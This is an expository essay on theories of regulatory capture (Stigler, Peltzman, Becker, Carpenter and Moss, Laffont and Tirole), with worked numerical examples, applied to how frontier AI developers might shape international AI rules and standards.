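# Regulatory capture across borders: the theories and their application to international AI rules

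## What regulatory capture means and who makes international AI rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or their enforcement, serve the regulated firms at the expense of the public interest. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying American agencies, such as the commissions that oversaw railways, airlines and radio. The same concern arises when governments write rules together. A bank or a software company may gain as much from shaping an international standard as from shaping a national law, and fewer people may be scrutinising the process.

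Since 2023 governments and standards bodies have produced voluntary codes, a treaty, a European law and a growing number of technical standards for artificial intelligence. Only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and they know far more about those models than officials do. They take part in rule-making by answering consultations, sending staff to standards committees and lobbying their home governments, which then negotiate with other governments. Critics who call the result capture make two different complaints, which need different evidence: some think the rules shut out small rivals, and others think the rules require too little of the big firms.

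### Narrow and broad definitions

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó gave two definitions of regulatory capture in a 2006 review of the research. In the broad sense, as Dickinson quotes him in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. Borges's *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases the narrow definition, broadening "monopolies" to "regulated firms".

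Neither definition fits international AI rules very well. The narrow definition suits an electricity company and the agency that sets its prices, but frontier AI developers compete with one another, and much international rule-making has no central agency. The broad definition covers too much. A charity that persuades a ministry to pay for a vaccine has affected state intervention, but hardly anyone would say it had captured the ministry.

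Carpenter and Moss (2014) give a more usable definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of studies mostly on American agencies. They say capture occurs when the regulated industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly moves regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards itself. The definition excludes single favours and covers both the drafting of a rule and its later enforcement. It does not specify a method, so it covers threats and shared habits of thought as well as money.

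People often confuse capture with influence, lobbying and corruption. A firm has influence if its input changes a rule, and the change may improve the rule. Lobbying is an activity, and it can fail. Corruption is one possible means of capture. Borges distinguishes between financial capture, in which the regulator gets a bribe, a donation or the promise of a job, and cultural capture, in which officials come to think like the firms and sincerely believe that this serves the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that firms often shape rules in subtle ways and that the process need not be corrupt. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that outright purchase of influence is probably the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges are more typical.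 The absence of bribery is therefore only weak evidence that capture has not happened.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write a rule's benefits as *B*, its costs as *K* and the loss due to capture as *C*. The rule is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some cutoff η, which can be zero. Capture is strong if it pushes the net benefit below the cutoff, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < η, and weak if the rule is still worth having. If a rule has benefits of 100, costs of 30 and a cutoff of zero, industry pressure could destroy nearly 70 units of value and the public would still be better off with the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. But their evidence comes mainly from American agencies, which are subject to judicial review and must invite public comment on proposed rules, while a G7 declaration faces neither check.

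### The Carpenter and Moss test

From their definition Carpenter and Moss derive three things that anyone who alleges capture ought to show:

1. A statement of the public interest in the matter, specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

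The first requirement, an account of the public interest, is hard to meet. Some people would define the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others by a welfare economist's sum of costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these definitions, but ask the accuser to commit to an account and defend it. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, offers the legislature's intent as one feasible benchmark, since courts already compare agencies' decisions with it. Across borders there is usually no legislature, and the nearest substitute is the mandate that governments gave the rule-making body. This is a weaker benchmark because firms may have influenced the mandate too. The account must also specify whose public counts, since a rule that favours one country's leading AI company may bring that country jobs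 and tax revenue while leaving everyone else worse protected.

The second and third requirements exist because scholars have often inferred capture just from the fact that an industry gained. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to succeed. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This left less room for new stations, and later writers attributed the decision to quiet pressure from existing ones. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception.

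A letter from 1892 that scholars have quoted for generations as proof of capture shows only that one interested observer predicted it, as Carpenter and Moss point out. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market, the nearest thing to a fully demonstrated case of capture, but even that case does not fully meet the third requirement.

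Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring evidence of intent may cause them to miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. That choice seems harder to justify for international rules, because delegates often negotiate in private and leave few records. A charge of capture there may fail the third requirement because outsiders lack the documents, which leaves it unproven but not refuted. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to establish, since the accuser must show that firms deliberately set out to change how officials think, and that officials did not simply change their minds.

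To see how the test works, suppose that twenty governments are drafting a rule that would make frontier developers report serious accidents involving their models, so that other countries can guard against a repeat. The first draft demands a full report within 24 hours. The secretariat consults five developers, and all of them ask for more time, saying that engineers can rarely tell within a day whether a fault lay in the model or in a customer's software. Two university laboratories and a retired air-accident investigator, none with a stake in the matter, give the same advice. The final rule requires a short warning within 24 hours and a full report within three weeks.

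The firms wanted a change, argued for it and saved money from it. The public interest is that other governments should learn of a danger in time to act. The warning still arrives on the first day, and the later report is more likely to be right, so the rule now suits the industry better but still serves its purpose. The charge of capture therefore fails the second requirement. It would also be weak on the third, since disinterested experts had recommended the same change. The conclusion would change if the developers had also had near misses removed from the rule, against those experts' advice, in wording that the secretariat copied from a company's submission.

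### Two directions of capture

Firms can influence rules in opposite directions. In entry-barrier capture, incumbents obtain rules that keep rivals out or raise their costs. George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes as treating regulation like any other product, is mainly about this kind of capture. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms weaken, delay or prevent rules that would bind them. The text of a law may stay the same while an agency enforces it weakly. Carpenter and Moss also include manoeuvres over jurisdiction. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and some banks have chosen their legal form to come under the least demanding supervisor. Both practices have clear parallels across borders.

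Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the other kind. One reason is that firms can unite behind it more easily, since lighter rules cut costs for the whole industry, while an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. The jurist Richard Posner, in the same volume, accepts the change in what firms want but concludes that a firm merely trying to escape a rule has not captured anything, so the term is no longer useful. This disagreement is partly about wording. One term is still convenient because in both kinds an organised industry gains rents, meaning profits above what competition would allow, at the expense of a scattered public. Another article in ProMarket makes this point about financial deregulation, where the industry won higher returns without necessarily trying to stifle competition.

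The remedies differ, however. Repeal can remove an entry barrier, but in a case of corrosive capture it would complete the weakening of regulation that the firms had begun. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the worst cases call for replacing the old rules with new ones.

Accusations of capture in AI and technology law often mix entry-barrier capture with corrosive capture. Dickinson warns that large technology companies will turn public fear into rules that entrench them, which is an entry-barrier charge. His main illustration is California's 2018 privacy act. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. That is corrosive capture, if it is capture at all. Dickinson adds that big firms could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. That may well be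 true, but almost any rule with fixed costs has this effect, so an entry-barrier charge needs separate evidence that the large firms sought the burden. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, itself sceptical of a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures rather than sought new barriers.

A single company can ask for stricter rules in one respect and weaker rules in another. In the same submission, it might support a licence for anyone who trains a large model, which would burden newcomers, and ask that the licence require no outside inspection. The test then has to be applied to each request separately.

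### Who makes the rules

No single international body regulates AI. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a landscape in which the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention exist alongside national frameworks that companies must satisfy all at once. The main bodies, and the people who decide in each, are these:

- In the G7, the leaders of seven large democracies, joined by the European Union, decide by consensus, and the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers that came out of their Hiroshima process is voluntary.
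- In the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, government delegates negotiated the AI convention, ministers adopted it in 2024, and each state decides for itself whether to ratify.
- In the EU, the European Parliament and the member governments adopt laws that the European Commission proposes, while the Commission and a board of national representatives assessed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025 according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), as adequate.
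- In ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations that run a joint committee on AI, national standards bodies vote on drafts, one vote per country, after experts whom those bodies nominate have written them.
- In CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, national members cast weighted votes, and the Commission then decides whether a standard will count as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.
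- In the network of national AI institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models agree among themselves on shared methods, which bind no company.
- For the UN's scientific panel on AI, the General Assembly appoints 40 experts on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and those experts write assessments, not rules.
- In the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, member states discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society but pass no binding rules.

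Companies have no vote in their own right in any of these bodies. To influence a rule, they have to persuade a government, a national standards body or the experts who draft the text. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to identify whom the companies persuaded and at which stage.

### Four conditions

According to theories of regulatory capture, certain circumstances make capture more likely. Four of these matter most for frontier AI, but all four can be present without capture having occurred.

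Technical complexity makes capture more likely because officials cannot easily judge what a model can do or what a proposed requirement would achieve. Concentrated industry interests also make it more likely, since a few firms each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while any one citizen stands to lose little. Low public attention, or low salience, makes it easier for officials to give way to industry because few voters will notice.

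The remaining condition is that regulators depend on the firms for expertise. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI skills. Universities might fill the gap, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. These ties do not prove that an expert's advice is slanted, but they make it harder for a government to find a second opinion independent of the industry.

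## Economic models of regulation as a favour to organised groups

Economists have built more theory on the concentration of industry interests than on any other condition that makes capture more likely. They first set out to explain why democratic governments have adopted many rules that cost consumers more than they earn producers, and kept them for decades, even though consumers have far more votes. Mancur Olson explained why the smaller side organises better, and George Stigler applied the idea to regulation. Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker then modelled how large a favour the organised group will receive.

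### Olson on small groups

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) considers who will pay to campaign for a favourable rule. Such a rule benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. If a rule is worth *G* to the whole group, one member gets a share *s* of the gain, and a campaign costs *C*, that member will pay for the campaign alone only if *sG* > *C*. This can easily hold in a group with a few large members, but almost never holds in a group of millions.

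Suppose a rule would earn five equal firms a total of $100 million and cost 50 million consumers a total of $150 million, and that a campaign for or against it costs $5 million. Each firm would gain $20 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out well ahead. The consumers, who would lose $3 each, could match that spending if everyone gave ten cents, but one person's ten cents wouldn't make any difference, so hardly anyone would give it.

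Most consumers will not know that the rule exists. Peltzman, in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), calls them "rationally ignorant", Anthony Downs's term, because the effort of finding out about the rule would outweigh what the rule costs them. According to Kahn's *The Politics of Unregulation*, many economists and lawyers concluded from this reasoning that representative democracy gives small pressure groups unwarranted weight.

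Very large groups, such as farmers and pensioners, do sometimes organise, so size alone cannot explain which groups do. One explanation is that lobbying organisations sell their members useful services and pay for the lobbying out of the proceeds. Stigler noted in 1971 that nobody had tested this. He thought economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign.

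### What Stigler thought industries want

Stigler's central claim in *The theory of economic regulation* is that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries demand, and asked what an industry would want to buy.

An industry can obtain cash subsidies from the state. American airlines received $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies up to 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail. But a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead. He thought the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, and that half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

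An industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938, and the federal deposit insurer had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. Peltzman's doctoral research, which Stigler supervised, also found that deposit insurance had substantially reduced entry. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman recalls that Stigler, who still believed that regulation had little effect of any kind, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer".

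Industries also want the state to discourage substitutes for their products and support complements. Butter producers, for example, would like it to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Industries may also want the state to fix prices, because a cartel with many members cannot easily stop them from undercutting one another.

Stigler thought that the political process limits what an industry gains from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they receive more than a profit-maximising cartel would give them. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Public procedure is also slow and expensive, and outsiders can influence decisions, as when towns prevent a railway from closing a line that loses money. An AI rule might therefore favour established firms as a group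 without giving the largest of them what it wanted.

Stigler argued that voters tolerate regulation that favours an industry because voting differs from shopping. A traveller can choose between train and plane on every trip, and people who never travel take no part in the choice. An election comes once in several years, covers every issue at once and includes everyone, interested or not. Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote on the oil quotas would have defeated them, but no such vote is held. A representative who turns down ten large industries gains ten determined opponents, while most of the consumers who benefit never hear about it. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer some of both. Voters have even less say in an international rule, since governments send the delegates and no electorate votes on the text.

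### Trucks and licences

Stigler's evidence came from the American states. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways, above all on short journeys. If interest groups shaped the limits, Stigler reasoned, heavier trucks should be legal where many farmers owned trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear. He added the quality of the roads, because the public would worry about damage to bad ones, and estimated

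weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + *c* × (average rail haul in miles) + *d* × (percentage of roads with a good surface).

All three factors worked in the direction Stigler expected. Across 48 states, an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks, and the equation accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks the figure was about 7,900 pounds, but the equation accounted for only a quarter of the variation. The estimated effect of road quality on the six-wheel limit was also too imprecise to be statistically significant, although Stigler wrote that all three factors were. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and to 14,000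 pounds if it served only one.

The correlation with rail hauls is weaker evidence than the Texas rule. States with long hauls tend to be large and thinly populated, and they might have allowed heavy trucks simply because they needed them. The regression does not measure what the railways did.

Stigler's other test concerned occupational licensing. He asked whether states licensed each of eleven occupations earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in big cities, and so could organise more easily. He reported that the nine statistically significant coefficients had the expected sign, but that more than half were not significant and the results were "not robust". Comparisons between occupations fitted the theory somewhat better. Average earnings in 1960 were $8,741 in the licensed professions he examined and $5,768 in the unlicensed ones, although this could mean that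 licences raise incomes, that well-paid groups obtain licences, or both. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, another contributor to the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, calls the empirical analysis crude and points out that two short case studies hardly cover regulation in general.

Stigler observed in passing that occupations with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, were unlicensed or only partly licensed. If one state restricted the supply of junior executives and pushed up their pay, employers would recruit in the next state. This bears directly on rules across borders, because an entry barrier is worth little when it covers only part of a market.

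### Peltzman's regulator and Becker's rival groups

In Stigler's theory, the industry wins outright. Peltzman's 1976 model gives consumers influence too. The regulator chooses a price *p* to maximise political support, *M*(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent higher prices, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful.

Profit itself depends on the price. Write it as π = *f*(*p*), and write *M*ₚ and *M*_π for the change in support when the price or the profit goes up by a small amount and the other stays the same. Raising the price slightly then changes support by *M*ₚ + *M*_π × *f*′(*p*). At the best price for the regulator this sum is zero, so

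*M*_π × *f*′(*p*) = −*M*ₚ.

The right-hand side is positive because *M*ₚ is negative, and *M*_π is also positive. So *f*′(*p*) must be positive, which means that profit is still rising at the price the regulator chooses. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the regulator sets a price below it. At the competitive price, the industry earns no profit above the normal return, and the regulator will set a higher price as long as the producers' gratitude for the first bit of profit outweighs the consumers' annoyance. Stigler's outright victory for the industry is the special case in which consumer anger loses the regulator no support.

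The model also explains why the same kind of agency can appear to favour industry in one market and consumers in another. A regulator that aims for a price between the competitive and monopoly levels will raise prices in an industry that was competitive and lower them in one that was a monopoly. Judging whether firms gained from a rule therefore requires knowing what the market would have looked like without it.

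Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled the groups and left out the regulator's own choices. One group seeks a subsidy and another pays for it, and each spends money on political pressure. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, the size of the groups and the deadweight loss, which is the part of the payers' loss that nobody receives. Deadweight loss arises when a tax or a high price makes people give up things that are worth more to them than they cost to make.

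The more deadweight loss a favour causes, the more the payers lose for each dollar the recipients gain, so the payers fight harder and the recipients have less to fight for. The less wasteful of two ways to deliver the same favour should therefore have the better chance of being adopted. Becker thought this could reconcile the view that government corrects market failures with the view that it serves the powerful, because rules that create more value than they destroy attract more support than opposition. His argument assumes that the payers can organise, which Olson doubted.

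### A worked example

An invented market shows how the pieces fit together. At price *p* consumers buy 100 − *p* units, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*). Consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − *p*)²/2. Let the regulator's support be

*w* × ln(profit) + (1 − *w*) × ln(consumer surplus),

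where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the political weight of the industry. Leaving out constants, this equals *w* × ln(*p* − 20) + (2 − *w*) × ln(100 − *p*). It reaches its maximum where *w*/(*p* − 20) = (2 − *w*)/(100 − *p*), and solving for the price gives

*p* = 20 + 40*w*.

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the regulator chooses a price of 40, halfway between the competitive price of 20 and the monopoly price of 60.

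| Industry weight *w* | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 | 512 |
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

The numbers illustrate Becker's point. When the price rises from 20 to 40, consumers lose 1,400 and the industry gains 1,200, so each unit of profit costs consumers about 1.2. When it rises from 40 to 60, they lose another 1,000 and the industry gains only 400, so each unit costs them 2.5. This rising cost per unit of profit is a reason to expect moderate favours more often than monopoly prices.

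*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008), a working paper on agricultural policy, separates the consequences of policy in models like Becker's from its causes. In the example, demand and cost, which an economist could estimate, determine the consequences. The cause is *w*, which nobody observes directly, and a researcher who infers *w* from the price cannot then use it to explain that price.

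### When most of the customers live abroad

Suppose the firm sells to the whole world and only a quarter of its customers live in its home country. Foreign customers cannot vote there, so the home government multiplies the weight on consumers by 0.25. That weight falls from 0.5 to 0.125, while the industry's stays at 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for the industry and 0.2 for consumers, and the government now prefers a price of 52. (The discount has to apply to the weight because, with logarithms, counting only a quarter of the surplus would add a constant to the government's objective and leave the preferred price unchanged.) If only a tenth of the customers lived at home, the preferred price would be about 56. A country with no producer has no profit to protect, so *w* is zero and its government wants a price of 20, the lowest at which the firm covers its costs.

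The firm's lobbying is the same at a price of 40 as at 52. Raising the price from 40 to 52 earns the firm 336, but costs its compatriots 162 and foreigners 486. The result is a net gain of 174 for the home country and a net loss of 312 for the world.

A home government could want such a price without any political pressure. If it ignored interest groups and maximised the sum of the firm's profit and its own citizens' surplus, it would choose a price of about 54, higher than the pressured government's choice. For a domestic market, the same calculation gives 20. When a market crosses borders, a rule that favours the home firm at the expense of outsiders may therefore be ordinary national self-interest, and whether it counts as capture depends on whose public interest is the standard.

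Politicians also give less weight to people in their own country who live outside their constituencies. The economist Winston describes a US House hearing at which a congressman from Detroit ignored estimates of airline deregulation's large national benefits and questioned the whole policy because he thought fares at Detroit's airport were too high.

### What "price" means in an AI rule

Hardly any AI rules set a price, so the price in an economic model like this one has to stand for the terms of access to advanced AI models or the cost of starting to develop them. The terms of access include fees and limits on who may use a model and for what. The cost of entry includes any licences, tests and audits a new developer must pay for. Fewer entrants mean less competition, which makes access more expensive. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, by Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz,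 similarly treats regulation as a means of raising rivals' costs.

The translation is loose because a high price brings a firm money, whereas a test or an audit costs money, and established firms have to pay for it too. They gain only if the requirement hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. Stigler's remark about occupations also applies here. Companies sell AI models across borders, so a licence in one country protects its holders only if that country also keeps out unlicensed foreign models, or if other countries require the same licence. An incumbent that wants an entry barrier therefore has a motive to ask for an international rule. A government that only wants safety has the same motive, because foreign models can also escape a safety rule that applies in only one country.

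The model also covers corrosive capture if *p* instead measures how lax a safety rule is. As the rule gets laxer, profit rises up to a point and public safety falls, so the regulator again chooses a rule between the safest and the most profitable. If part of the danger falls on people in other countries, the home government will accept a laxer rule than if all of it fell at home.

The model does not determine what a home government that prefers 52 and another government that prefers 20 will agree on. That depends on who can do without an agreement and who has something to trade, which can be learned only from records of actual negotiations. The model also assumes that the regulator knows the unit cost of 20, whereas models of hidden information do not.

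Governments also have security motives. A government may want strong AI companies for military reasons, or may want to keep their best AI models from a rival state. Neither aim is about winning producers' support or avoiding consumers' opposition, but an economist who fitted the model to that government's behaviour would interpret both as a high *w*.

Catastrophic risk is the most serious omission, because the model includes only buyers and sellers. Suppose that each unit sold also imposes an expected harm of 20 on people who never bought anything. The price that maximises everyone's welfare is then 40, the production cost plus the harm, which is also the price the regulator chose under equal political weights. A reader who saw only the price could not tell whether the regulator had yielded to the industry or protected bystanders. The industry's profit would be a clue, since a tax could produce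 the same price but give the 1,200 to the treasury. Nobody can yet estimate the expected harm from an advanced AI model with anything like this precision, so in practice the two explanations are even harder to separate.

### The deregulation objection

The theory faced contrary evidence soon after Stigler published it. From the mid-1970s the United States removed many controls on prices and entry in airlines, railways, trucking and stockbroking, often despite strong resistance from those industries. If the industries had acquired the controls and had the political power to keep them, they should have kept them. Congress had also passed sweeping laws on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, in a wave that began before Stigler's article appeared. These laws affected many industries, and Peltzman says in the essay that Conversable Economist quotes that the industries "invariably"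 resisted them.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, judged the theory's success in light of these changes. He argued that regulation can use up the profits that sustain it. Protected firms let their costs rise, or compete in ways that the rules do not cover, until little profit is left to defend. In the worked example, suppose that years of protection let the unit cost drift up from 20 to 60. The regulator's best price with equal weights is now 70, at which profit is only 300 and consumer surplus 450. If competition would bring cost and price back down to 20, deregulation would now gain consumers 2,750 and cost the industry 300, compared with 1,400 and 1,200 when the cost was still 20. The regulator can therefore find deregulation much more attractive even if the political weights stay the same.

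The railways fit this account well. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers in 1970 and 1971, when he sat on a committee planning to open rail and road freight to more competition. The railways' profits from regulation had vanished by then, and the largest railway, the Penn Central, had just filed for bankruptcy. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the shippers, who stood to gain from it, did little. Then the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan went no further.

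A few years later Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months. Every item on the committee's 1971 agenda became law within five years. Peltzman attributes the reversal to inflation, which had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and to the nationalised Penn Central's losses of several billion dollars, which Congress was covering.

Trucking is harder for the reply to explain. In 1971 truckers and their union were the main beneficiaries of regulation and lobbied to keep it. Under the theory, a compact group with that much to lose should have been able to prevent deregulation. The explanation that inflation raised the weight on consumers was offered only after deregulation had happened. Unless someone can measure the weights beforehand, the theory fits either outcome equally well.

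Peltzman later narrowed the claim. He now thinks that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and he concedes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends. He still defends the prediction that once a regulator exists, the industry will organise around it and have a prominent part in what it does, although other organised groups may too. Rules that serve health or safety can also end up favouring large firms. Peltzman's examples are the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can more easily afford to meet, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks left the market.

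AI safety rules resemble the pollution and drug laws more than airline licences. On Peltzman's revised account, it would not be surprising if developers opposed such rules at first and then did much to shape how officials apply them. The theory is little help in predicting whether governments will adopt the rules.

### Carpenter on inferring capture from who gains

Stigler's method for detecting capture was to deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects because, as he wrote in a later version of the essay, announced goals can mislead. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter rejects this method in his three-part test for capture and has shown with a mathematical model why it fails.

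Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, imagined a regulator who approves new products, with drugs as the main case, and who wants to keep a reputation for protecting the public. The producers have no political influence and are all equally good, although patients may press for a cure. The regulator does not know how dangerous a product is and learns from trials. Observed harm up to time *t* is

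*X*(*t*) = μ*t* + σ*z*(*t*),

where μ is the true danger, *z*(*t*) is random noise and σ is the amount of noise. Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting has a value, because another month of data may reveal a problem. The regulator approves only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting longer.

Large and old firms have an advantage in Carpenter's model even if no firm influences the regulator. The regulator knows more about a firm that has submitted many products, so it has less to learn about the next one and less reason to wait. Carpenter finds that such a firm can expect faster and more likely approval even if its safety record is below average. The regulator also approves the first product for a disease faster than later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better, and large firms tend to enter such markets earlier.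 Finally, a delay that a large firm can survive may ruin a small one. The model does not rule out capture, and Carpenter notes that political influence could add to these advantages.

The history of drug regulation supports doubts about Stigler's method, which treats an industry's later advantage from a law as evidence that the industry wanted it. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter points out that the established drug companies fought hard against the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though they stood to benefit most from them.

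In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) describe the same weakness in the wider research. Many studies have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what the industry wanted, but few have ruled out other explanations. The agency may have been representing a legitimate interest or sensibly taking account of differences between firms, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing on that issue. ProMarket adds that there are no agreed measures of capture and few qualified people who could apply such measures without bias.

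If governments required approval before a company could release an advanced AI model, Carpenter's result would probably apply. Officials would know most about the developers whose earlier models they had tested, and those developers would get quicker decisions even from an honest agency. To establish capture, an accuser would need to compare companies with similar testing histories but different amounts of lobbying, and show that lobbying led to the quicker decisions. There are only a handful of frontier developers, which may be too few for that comparison.

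## Models of regulators who depend on the firms for information

In Peltzman's model, the regulator knows the firm's supply costs. Real regulators often have to ask the firm, which gains if they believe its costs are high. Laffont and Tirole built a theory of capture on this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final journal version 1991).

### A legislature, an agency and a firm

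In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature called Congress decides what to pay a monopoly for its output. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress lacks the time and expertise to find out, so it employs an agency. The agency learns the truth with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing.

Whatever the agency learns is hard evidence that it can prove to Congress. It can hide the evidence by claiming that its search failed, but it cannot invent any. The firm knows what the agency has found and can offer it something for its silence. Laffont and Tirole think that cash bribes are feasible but uncommon, and that hopes of a later job with the firm or its lawyers are more pervasive. They also mention friendships, contributions to the politicians who oversee the agency, and a firm's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public. *A Dynamic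 Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that economists often treat jobs and bribes as substitutes.

Such favours are usually worth less to the official than they cost the firm. An official would usually prefer the cash to an expensive dinner, and a bribe carries a risk of prosecution. Laffont and Tirole represent this loss by λ. The firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency the equivalent of one dollar.

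### The price of an honest report

An invented example shows why the firm would pay for silence. Suppose the firm's basic cost of supplying a service is either 480 or 600, with equal probability. Its managers can cut that cost by an amount *e*, but the effort imposes a burden on them equivalent to *e*²/720. The legislature reimburses the cost it observes and adds a fee for the effort.

If the legislature wants a high-cost firm to cut its cost by 240, from 600 to 360, it must pay a fee of 80, because 240²/720 = 80. A low-cost firm could pretend to be a high-cost one. It would reach 360 by cutting only 120, which is a burden of 20, and would keep the other 60. To stop it from pretending, the legislature has to offer it a contract that leaves it 60 anyway. This is the firm's information rent, the gain it keeps because the regulator does not know what the firm knows. As long as *e* is at least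 120, the rent is

*R* = *e*²/720 − (*e* − 120)²/720 = *e*/3 − 20,

so it grows with the effort that the legislature demands of a high-cost firm.

If the agency proves that the cost is low, the legislature can stop paying the rent and the firm loses 60. The firm will therefore spend up to 60 to keep the agency quiet, of which the agency receives at most *R*/(1 + λ). To prevent collusion, the legislature must pay the agency a bonus *b* for reporting that is at least as large:

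*b* ≥ *R*/(1 + λ).

If half of any side payment is lost in transfer, λ is 1 and the bonus must be at least 60/2 = 30. A high-cost firm has no rent to protect, so the agency needs no bonus for reporting that the cost is high.

### Blunter rules

The legislature can also change the rule. Suppose the agency finds proof half the time and the legislature wants to spend as little as possible. (In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress counts the firm's profit as part of social welfare but dislikes raising taxes to pay for it.) The last column below shows the average amount the public pays beyond what it would pay if it knew the firm's cost, excluding the agency's ordinary salary.

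| Situation | Effort demanded of a high-cost firm | Information rent | Bonus | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorruptible agency | 240 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Corruptible agency, bonus, same rule | 240 | 60 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Corruptible agency, bonus, blunter rule | 180 | 40 | 20 | 26.25 |
| Corruptible agency, no bonus, same rule | 240 | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| Corruptible agency, no bonus, blunter rule | 120 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

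Demanding less effort is wasteful if the firm does have high costs, but it reduces the rent and therefore what the firm would pay for the regulator's silence. The journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), lists this reduction in the stakes as its first result. Economists call such a contract a low-powered incentive scheme because the firm keeps less of what it saves.

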